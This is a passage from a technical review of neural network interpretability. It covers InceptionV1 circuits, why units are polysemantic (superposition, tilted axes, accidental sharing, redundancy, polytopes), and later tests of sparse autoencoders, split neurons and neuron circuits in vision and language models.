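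In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah described InceptionV1 as about 30% reverse engineered "as measured by neuron count". This measure is generous because it covers only the first of the two steps in the 2020 talk's account of reverse engineering, which were understanding the units and then understanding the weights that connect them. The curve circuit was the largest that anyone had reverse engineered, and its 50,000 parameters are about 1% of the several million in InceptionV1. Olah acknowledged that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

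The standard for understanding a unit also varied. The curve detectors received months of study, while many other early units received only a few minutes. No outside group checked the 3,000 descriptions, though raters had checked the labels from Network Dissection.

Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At three months for every ten units, a team would need 250 years to work through all 10,000. The actual time would be shorter, because much of the early work went into developing methods that apply to other units, and related units need only one explanation. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) proposes reducing the labour with a program that removes the connections a chosen feature doesn't need, leaving a smaller circuit for a person to interpret.

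### Why study so few units?

Olah and colleagues defend their narrow focus by comparing it to natural science. They argue that statements about a small circuit are easy to test, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict how changing a weight will affect it, while statements about a whole network are hard to make precise and even harder to test. They accept that statements about circuits are much narrower, but hope that researchers can eventually break down claims about the whole network into claims about circuits. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls the small pieces an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability.

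Cammarata and colleagues add that not every unit needs a full investigation. They say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that months of work mostly added detail. A team could cover a whole network much faster if quick impressions were usually right, but one family of units is little evidence that they are, particularly when even an educated guess would have predicted curve detectors in an image network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who studied reference images for units in the same network predicted its responses only a little better than people who saw no reference images.

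Christiano defends the approach on different grounds. Researchers hardly ever understood any part of a network well, and Christiano considered this the main obstacle, so it was premature to worry about scaling their methods. If people learned to explain small parts reliably, they could probably automate the steps later.

All of these arguments assume that the parts studied so far resemble the rest. Christiano suspected that curve detectors could be among the easiest circuits to explain, and that even a single unit chosen at random might be far harder to replace. The reasons *Curve Detectors* gives for choosing curves support this suspicion. Researchers can easily draw curves, the units are only a few layers from the input, and most people already accept that networks contain edge detectors, which are only slightly simpler. The curve units are also rotated copies of one another, while no such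 symmetry relates units for different objects, such as wheels and whiskers.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), one of the Circuits articles, describes a family of units that nobody had thought to look for. They respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team could explain these units as well, so its methods aren't limited to features that people already expect. But these units are also in early vision and come in rotated copies, so explaining them doesn't show that later units are as easy to explain.

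A circuit for dog heads is a better reply because it spans four layers and involves recognisable parts of animals. Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit combines them to respond to a head facing either way. A simpler network could have ignored direction and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. If this explanation is right, removing a unit in the right-facing pathway should mainly affect animals facing right. Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify such animals, but gives no figures. Nobody rewrote this circuit by hand, as Olah had done for curves, so the strongest evidence that a person can fully explain a circuit still comes from curves, which were probably the easiest case.

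## Why one unit carries several meanings

Olah and colleagues suggested that InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs in some units because of superposition, which lets a layer store more features than it has units. Other mechanisms can produce polysemantic units too. Depending on the cause, a researcher might find cleaner units by choosing better axes, widening the network or retraining it, or might not find them at all. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that many researchers and grantmakers treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, although the first is an observation and the second is a possible explanation for it.

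Whether a unit has several meanings also depends on what counts as one meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a network might learn something useful that people have no concept for. They preferred to define a feature as something a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. By that definition, nobody can tell from AlexNet alone whether the filter that responds to sheep, horses and cows has three meanings or one.

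### More directions than units

A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If every feature has its own perpendicular direction, a later unit can read one feature without picking up any of the others. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and for any fixed tolerance, their number grows exponentially with the number of units.

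The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. When n directions share d units, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) can't be smaller than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to analyse how well a network can recover overlapping features. For 5,120 features in 512 units, the limit is only about 0.04, though an actual arrangement may not reach it.

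Even small overlaps cause interference. If a feature has strength 10 and its direction overlaps a second feature's direction by 0.04, a unit that measures the second feature picks up 0.4 even when the second feature is absent. One such error may be harmless, but hundreds at once could add up. Features can therefore share units with little interference only if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

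*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which two features share one unit. Each feature is 1 in a fraction p of images and 0 in the rest, independently of the other. The unit has no ReLU, and its value h is the first feature minus the second. The next layer reads the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and the next layer misses both.

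Both features are present in a fraction p² of images, so the average squared error, added over the two features, is 2p². If the unit stored only the first feature, the error would be p. For features present in 5% of images, sharing the unit gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing only one. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU in the next layer, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

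### What toy networks learn

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out whether training produces such arrangements. The input x was a list of invented features, each of which was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Training minimized the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. Because the researchers invented the features, they knew exactly what the network had to store, which nobody knows for InceptionV1.

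With five features and two hidden numbers, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden numbers.

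A simplified version of the loss shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose that all features are equally important, the biases are zero, and only one feature is present at a time, with value 1. The loss is then

Σ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ ReLU(W_j · W_i)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network stores weakly or not at all. The second runs over all ordered pairs of different features and is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would count as much as positive ones. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another have overlaps of −1/2, so their six ordered pairs would give a loss of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles would give a loss of only 1. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing, so the network can store all three features with zero loss.

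As sparsity and importance varied, the best arrangement often changed abruptly between giving a feature its own dimension, having it share one, and leaving it out. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found the same three outcomes in a different toy model. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing helps in that model only if the average of a feature's fourth power, divided by the square of its average square, is more than 3. For a feature that is +1 or −1 equally often in a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, this ratio is 1/p, so sharing helps only if the feature is present in less than a third of inputs. The feature must also be neither very important nor very unimportant.

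The simplest toy model has no ReLU on its hidden layer, so it has no preferred axes and can't explain why particular units become polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained a version with 10 features and 5 units. Every unit represented one feature when each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, and every unit was polysemantic when each feature was present in 5% to 8% of them. At frequencies in between, the network had both kinds of unit. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may show a less clear pattern.

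Another toy network approximately computed the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 units, even with the features in superposition. Many of its units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a unit would suggest a single meaning, but the weaker ones would come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues compare this with neurons in language models. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet also had consistent top images and many weak responses to other things. This resemblance is only suggestive, because a unit that detected only Monarchs, but did so badly, would look much the same.

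### Three features in two neurons

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with colours. Suppose that two neurons store red, green and blue along these directions:

red = (1, 0)
green = (−1/2, √3/2)
blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The three features share two dimensions, so each has two thirds of a dimension. To recover a colour's strength, the next layer takes the dot product of the two neurons' activations with that colour's direction, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If only green is present, with strength 1, the neurons have activations of −0.5 and about 0.87. The dot products are −0.5 for red, 1 for green and −0.5 for blue, so after the ReLU only green remains, with its original strength of 1.

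Now set one neuron to zero, as in an ablation experiment:

| Colour present | Both neurons intact | First neuron removed | Second neuron removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red 1 | Nothing | Red 1 |
| Green | Green 1 | Green 0.75 | Green 0.25, blue 0.25 |
| Blue | Blue 1 | Blue 0.75 | Green 0.25, blue 0.25 |

Removing the first neuron erases red and weakens green and blue to three quarters of their original strength. Removing the second leaves red intact but makes green and blue indistinguishable.

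Naming these neurons "red" and "green", after the colours that activate them most, would misdescribe their roles. Ablating the "red" neuron eliminates red, as its name suggests, but also removes a quarter of the strength of green and blue. The name "green" is less accurate still, because ablating that neuron harms blue exactly as much as green.

A neuron's apparent role also depends on later layers. Suppose these layers register a colour only when its strength is above 0.5. Removing the first neuron then affects only the detection of red, so the neuron looks like a dedicated red detector. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, removing the same neuron stops the network from detecting any of the three colours, so the neuron looks essential to the whole network.

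The code works only if few colours are present at once. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out to (0, 0), which is also the code for no colour. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same code as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two colours may be present, every code has only one possible meaning, but the simple readout still distorts the strengths. When red and green are both at 1, it returns 0.5 for each.

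Larger layers can handle more features active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a similar readout with a negative bias can identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features in d units, provided the features are either 0 or 1 and their directions are suitably spread out. If the features are active at random, the readout almost always succeeds with many more, up to roughly d divided by the logarithm of the number of features.

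The two neurons in the colour example can have negative activations, unlike units after a ReLU. A ReLU would erase blue by turning its code into (0, 0). In the toy model with a ReLU in the hidden layer, training produced a kind of binary code. One feature activated the first of two units, another activated the second, and a third activated both. Removing the first unit erases the first feature and makes the third look like the second, so ablation is no easier to interpret.

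### Clean features on tilted axes

A unit can respond to several features even if the layer has room for all of them. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each aligned with the axis of a different neuron. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions are still perpendicular.

Removing a neuron does not distinguish this case from superposition. Suppose two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Removing the first neuron makes them indistinguishable, and removing the second halves the strength of each. The same kinds of damage occur in the colour example. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each of these two features its own axis, whereas no rotation can give three colours an axis each in a plane.

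Tilted axes can't fully explain why units in AlexNet carry several meanings, because a random rotation cut the number of matched concepts by 80%. The features might still be partly tilted, since Leavitt and Morcos, and separately Fong and Vedaldi, found directions that did better than single units. But superposition would also make well-chosen directions better than units, so neither result distinguishes between the two explanations.

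### Units that share by accident

Features can also end up on the same unit by chance. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), show that this can happen even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Because the weights start out random, some unit will respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. A penalty on total activation during training favours representing each feature with a single unit, usually the one that responded to it most at the start. Sometimes the same unit responds most to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, and can end up representing both. Noise in the units can have a similar effect to the penalty.

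With n features and m units, any two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m. In the simplest version of the model, two features keep sharing a unit if one makes it positive and the other makes it negative, because the output ReLU then removes the interference. This happens in about half of the pairs that share a leading unit. There are about n²/2 pairs of features in total, so roughly n²/(4m) units should become polysemantic. For 256 features, that is 64 units in a layer of 256, but only 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations agreed fairly well with this estimate.

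The model favoured accidental sharing because each simulated input contained only one feature, so two features on the same unit were never confused. If features occurred together, training could reduce the loss by separating them. The hidden units could also take negative values, unlike the ReLU units in an image classifier.

If most polysemantic units arose by chance, removing one would erase every feature assigned to it and leave other features intact. Because the features would lie along the unit axes, a random rotation would make the units harder to name, as it did in AlexNet. But no rotation could separate two features on the same axis.

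Retraining would be a better test than ablation or rotation. Accidental pairings should change with the starting weights and become rarer in wider layers. Pairings caused by superposition should be more regular, because in the toy models features that rarely occurred together tended to share a dimension, while those that often did tended to be perpendicular. The mixture of cars and dogs in InceptionV1 fits that pattern, but it is only one example, and Olah and colleagues thought of the explanation after seeing it.

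How to prevent polysemanticity depends on what causes it. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing total activation, although this made the reconstructions less accurate. In the model of Lecomte et al., the same penalty helps produce polysemantic units.

### Copies that protect against noise

Another possibility is that networks spread features over many units because this protects against damage. Bereska and Gavves discuss this explanation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and credit it to *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024). Dropout will sometimes remove a feature completely if one unit carries all of it, but if 40 units carry it equally, switching off one removes only 2.5% of the feature.

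Spreading each feature over many units makes units polysemantic even when a layer has more units than features. Suppose a layer has 400 units and 100 features, and each feature is spread over 40 units. The average unit then helps represent 100 × 40/400 = 10 features. A wide layer has room for this redundancy, and dropout or other noise during training makes it useful.

On this account, removing one unit should slightly weaken many features, and only removing many units should cause serious damage. The right rotation could collect the copies of each feature onto a single axis, because the layer has more units than features.

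Some of these predictions have held in image classifiers. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, heavy dropout reduced both the damage from removing one unit and the number of units that matched a concept. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But a unit that no longer matches a label isn't necessarily polysemantic, and the experiment doesn't show how redundant layers are when trained without dropout.

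Redundancy and superposition also use a layer's capacity in opposite ways, since copies take up room that additional features would need. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80% of the filters from a layer of VGG-19 and recovered most of the accuracy by retraining, which suggests that the layer had spare capacity. But the retrained network may have packed the same features more tightly into the remaining filters, so superposition could also explain the result.

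### Meanings that depend on strength

All the explanations so far treat a feature as a direction and its strength as the distance along that direction. Black, Sharkey and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Doubling all the activations in a layer leaves their direction unchanged but can switch later ReLU units on or off. Suppose the activation along some direction is a, the "dog" score is a, and the "wolf" score is max(0, 2a − 3). At a = 2, the scores are 2 and 1, so the network's answer is "dog". At a = 4, they are 4 and 5, so the answer is "wolf". Black and colleagues saw this happen in InceptionV1, which classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up the activations of a hidden layer.

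Black and colleagues propose describing networks with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Each later ReLU unit divides the space of a layer's activations into a part where the unit is on and a part where it is off, and together these boundaries cut the space into a huge number of polytopes. Within each polytope, no later unit switches on or off, so the rest of the network, up to the class scores, computes fixed weighted sums plus constants. Neighbouring polytopes usually have similar sums, and they suggest that a meaning belongs to a group of neighbouring polytopes. If so, the effect of removing a unit should depend on which group the activations are in, and no rotation of the activation space would give each unit a single meaning at every activation strength.

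Black and colleagues tested the idea on the language model GPT-2 and on a version of InceptionV1 with added batch normalization. When they grouped similar activations together, most of the groups had a single meaning. InceptionV1 also had slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between photographs of different classes than between photographs of the same class. This difference grew towards the output layer and was absent in an untrained network. They also expected the network's prediction to change where boundaries were dense, but this was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the normal activations and zero, yet the prediction also often changed when the activations were scaled up, where there were few boundaries.

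These results don't rule out directions as units of meaning. The density of boundaries is also compatible with superposition, since a network that stores overlapping directions needs ReLUs to suppress interference between them. Black and colleagues used a standard method for breaking activations into a few components and found directions in both networks that mostly had a single meaning. They conceded that polytopes do not yet provide a way to divide a network into parts that people can understand separately. Their scaling experiments are better evidence that a direction's meaning holds only within a certain range of strengths.

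Some features may need more than one direction even at normal strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a single direction, including features spread over several interacting sets of dimensions. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 may be a simple case in an image network. A curve's angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so no single direction can represent it. The ten detectors each cover part of the range, and removing one should mainly affect curves near its preferred angle.

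### Has anyone shown that the layers are crowded?

Elhage and colleagues point out that polysemantic units in InceptionV1 become more common in later layers, as superposition would predict. Later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and rare features interfere less with each other when they share a unit. But later layers may also have more features per unit, which would produce more accidental pairings, and people may find it harder to recognise what the features there have in common.

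Better evidence would be a layer from which one can accurately recover more features than it has units. Fong and Vedaldi fitted filter combinations for 1,189 concepts in layers with as few as 64 filters, but many of those concepts are related, such as an animal and its head, so the network may not store them as separate features, or use them all.

In the most recent reviews, Shi and colleagues conclude that the relative contributions of tilted axes, redundancy and superposition to polysemantic units in a trained network "have not been measured", and Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Barez and colleagues add that current methods for extracting features can find interpretable directions even in layers without superposition, so finding such directions doesn't show that a layer has superposition.

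## Later tests of neurons against directions and sparse features

If neurons fail to explain whole networks because each one has several meanings, units with a single meaning should do better. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several replacements for the neuron and tested some of them in similar ways, checking whether people can name the new units and whether changing a unit changes the output in the way its name implies. If the replacements succeed where neurons failed, the neuron was the wrong unit, but if they fail too, explaining a whole network as a collection of nameable parts was probably too ambitious a goal.

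### Units that researchers have to learn

Researchers can test a network's neurons as they are, but they have to learn directions. Mueller and colleagues' survey of causal methods distinguishes supervised and unsupervised ways of learning them. Supervised methods need labelled examples or a hypothesis about how the network does its task, so they can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Like the classifiers in earlier studies, they can also pick up information that the network doesn't use. Unsupervised methods need no labels, but their results depend on the training procedure. If either kind of method finds nothing useful, the network may still contain useful directions that the search missed.

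The best-known unsupervised method is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions d_i:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

Each strength f_i(x) comes from a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU, so it is never negative. Training minimizes

|x − x′|² + λ Σ f_i(x)

where x′ is the approximation and every direction has length 1. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero on any one input.

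In the earlier example of three colours in two neurons, green had the code (−0.5, 0.87). Describing this code with directions along the two neuron axes takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37. A single direction for green needs a strength of only 1, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The researcher chooses λ and the number of directions, and both affect which features emerge. Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational because it trains features to reconstruct the activations, whether or not later layers use those features.

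### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that Olah's team understood best. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. Gorton examined photographs from ten activation bands, from zero to each feature's maximum, instead of relying on the strongest examples.

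Some features were easier to name than the units that contributed most to them. For example, one unit in layer 3b responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into one feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same angle.

The ten curve units left gaps between the angles they covered. Gorton repeated the earlier test with drawn curves and found features that matched the known units and others that filled several of the gaps. The layer evidently has information about these intermediate angles, even though no single unit is devoted to them. However, the autoencoder had eight features for every unit, and angles vary continuously. A larger autoencoder might divide them more finely, so there may be no fixed number of missing detectors.

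Another unit, 3b:359, responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, this feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the number of meanings a unit seems to have depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

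Gorton presented these results as examples and did not remove or activate any features. The results support the naming claim but do not show whether the rest of InceptionV1 uses the new curve features. Setting those features to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy, as Olah's team did with the curve units, would help answer this.

Features can also be harder to locate than units. Layer 3b has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained on only one of them, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. In a later autoencoder for the whole layer, no feature was entirely within that branch. The most concentrated one had about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

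### Do larger networks have clearer units?

If units have several meanings because a layer has more features than units, a larger network might give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

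In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each network and tested each unit with 30 people. This is better evidence about typical units than the curve detectors are, because nobody selected the units for being easy to explain.

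Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when the reference images were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with synthesized images. Larger networks and larger training sets made little difference, and participants did slightly worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet.

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, which used the two photographs that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task harder by using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at that level, and with synthesized images it was close to chance. Units that people understood well on the easy task were not always easy to understand on the harder one. Gale and colleagues had found the same weakness in AlexNet.

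Larger networks evidently don't automatically produce clearer units. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a larger network may also learn more features and so have just as many per neuron.

### Splitting a unit without changing the network

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer, so putting its output back into the network usually changes the network's behaviour. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* by dividing up the incoming weights of units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

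They first looked for units that contributed to the scores of at least two classes. For each pair of classes, they then calculated how much every unit in the layer below contributed to the unit's activation for each class. They counted the unit as polysemantic if the two patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. Unit 1660, for example, contributed to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two patterns had a similarity of 0.47.

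They replaced each such unit with three new ones. The first leaves out the inputs that mainly matter for cauliflowers, and the second leaves out those that mainly matter for clocks. Both include the remaining, shared inputs, so the third unit keeps only those and the network subtracts it to avoid counting them twice. Suppose that on a photograph of a clock, the clock inputs contribute 6, the cauliflower inputs −1 and the shared inputs 2, giving an original activation of 7. The new units have activations of 8, 1 and 2, and 8 + 1 − 2 = 7, so the rest of the network receives the same value as before.

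On new images of the first class, the first new unit's activation averaged 114% of the original unit's, and the second's averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the averages were −21% and 125%. The split therefore works on images that were not used to make it. But much of this separation was to be expected, because the researchers had removed from each new unit the inputs that mattered most for the other class. They also measured only activations. To support the causal claim, they would have to remove the clock unit and show that the network gets worse at recognising clocks but not cauliflowers.

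*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) extended the method so that it needs no class labels. For each unit, the method collects the image regions that activate it most and calculates how much each input contributed in each region. A clustering program groups regions with similar contributions, and each group becomes a subunit. Each incoming weight is assigned to the subunit or subunits for which it matters most, or shared equally if none stands out. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits add up to the original unit.

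Both methods assume that different inputs indicate different meanings, which is not always true. Clustering by inputs could split InceptionV1's dog-head unit into one subunit for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, although "dog head" already describes the unit well.

### Easier to name and easier to control

Bağcı and colleagues compared their subunits with the original neurons and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, mostly in a vision transformer called DINOv2. This is not a convolutional network, but the comparison is one of the few to measure both how nameable the units are and how well the network works with them. One measure was the average similarity of the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit, according to the network's own representation of them. Another tested names more directly. The researchers chose a single concept for each unit, used it to predict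 the unit's activations on new images, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A selection of the results, with both measures multiplied by 100, shows how much the methods differ:

| Units | Similarity of top images | Correlation with one concept | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
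| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

Sparse features are not always easier to name than neurons. The top images for each of the basic autoencoder's features were less similar to each other than those for each neuron, and the JumpReLU version did worse than the neurons on both measures. The better autoencoders clearly beat the neurons but lowered the network's accuracy by one to three points. DUNE kept the accuracy because its method guarantees that the subunits add up to the original neurons.

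Even the best correlation was only 0.34. For a unit with that correlation, a single concept would account for about 12% of the variation in activation. Names were more accurate for the better units, but a typical unit's name still doesn't describe most of what the unit does. The correlations may be low partly because the measure relied on another network to estimate how strongly each concept was present.

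The researchers also tested whether changing subunits could remove one object from a description without removing others. They asked a model that describes photographs questions such as whether an image contained a cake, and identified the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". They then set these subunits to large negative values and checked whether the new description omitted the cake but still mentioned the other objects. At several rates of successful removal, changing DUNE subunits preserved more of the other objects than changing whole neurons or features from the four best autoencoders.

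This suggests that the subunits have cleaner causal effects as well as clearer names. But forcing a subunit to a large negative value is an extreme change, like amplifying a filter fiftyfold, so the result is weaker evidence about what the subunits normally contribute.

Splitting neurons also does not solve the problem of distributed codes. Bağcı and colleagues note that, because their method treats each neuron separately, subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept. If 40 neurons each carry a little information about cakes, the method may produce 40 cake subunits. Each is easier to name than the neuron it came from, but a full explanation would still have to describe how they work together.

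### Swapping neurons and sparse features in language models

Researchers have tested sparse features most extensively in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionaries' training data contained only text. Changing features altered the model's behaviour in ways that matched their labels. This shows that a feature can be sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

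*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares neurons, sparse features and learned directions on the same causal test. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question whose third option is correct, and some of its features represent the position of the correct answer. The researchers run the model on a second question, whose first option is correct, and copy the values of those features into the first run. The model should now choose the first option of the original question. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

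For neurons and sparse features, the researchers trained a program to select which ones to swap. For directions, they trained the directions themselves to score well on this test. They also tried swapping the whole vector of activations. The average scores across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| What the features should represent | Learned directions | Selected neurons | Selected sparse features | Whole vector |
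|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| The answer itself (science questions) | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| The carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Learned directions beat neurons by 3 to 7 points on these tasks, while sparse features did worse than neurons by 3 to 14 points. The learned directions had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the kind of swap that the test measures. Neither the sparse autoencoders nor the neurons had this training, so it does not explain why sparse features did worse than neurons.

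The neurons' strong performance is particularly surprising because the benchmark counts any number in a hidden vector as a neuron, and most of the vectors it tests come from the model's residual stream. This stream carries information between layers and has no ReLU or similar step to favour its axes, so there was little reason to expect its neurons to line up with concepts. But the score does not depend on how many neurons the researchers swap, so these results don't show that a concept depends on only a few of them.

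All the methods did badly on the carried digit. The model may not add numbers by carrying, in which case no choice of unit would help. Or it may represent the digit in a way that no set of directions captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, found that methods with non-linear transformations were substantially better at locating such variables. However, a sufficiently flexible transformation might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

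### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the size of a circuit depends heavily on which values in the network are treated as neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a small fully connected network, called an MLP. Inside it, a non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, as ReLU does in an image network, and the MLP then mixes the neurons into an output vector. Earlier comparisons with sparse features had used the numbers in this output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

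The researchers tested these circuits on grammar. Given the words "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to such preferences, then tested the highest-ranked ones on new sentences. With an improved method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference when all the others were set to their average activations. Setting only those 200 to their averages eliminated almost all of it. Circuits of sparse features had to be about as large to do equally well.

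For this task, a small set of neurons was nearly necessary and sufficient, as the 20 units for ski resorts were in VGG-16. The same caution applies about choosing units by their effect. The sentences also followed only four simple patterns.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified 257 neurons with large contributions, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. They also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, this fairly mild change could switch the model's top answer from the capital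 to the state, which fits the neuron's description.

These neurons passed demanding causal tests, so the remaining difficulty was the size of the explanation. When the researchers also selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve just over 80% of the preference between singular and plural verbs. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Sparse features would not obviously help, since their circuits were about the same size.

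Changing how a network is trained can also simplify its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. A circuit in such a network may be much easier to explain, but, as with the penalty on class selectivity, it doesn't show how a network trained without the constraint does the same task.
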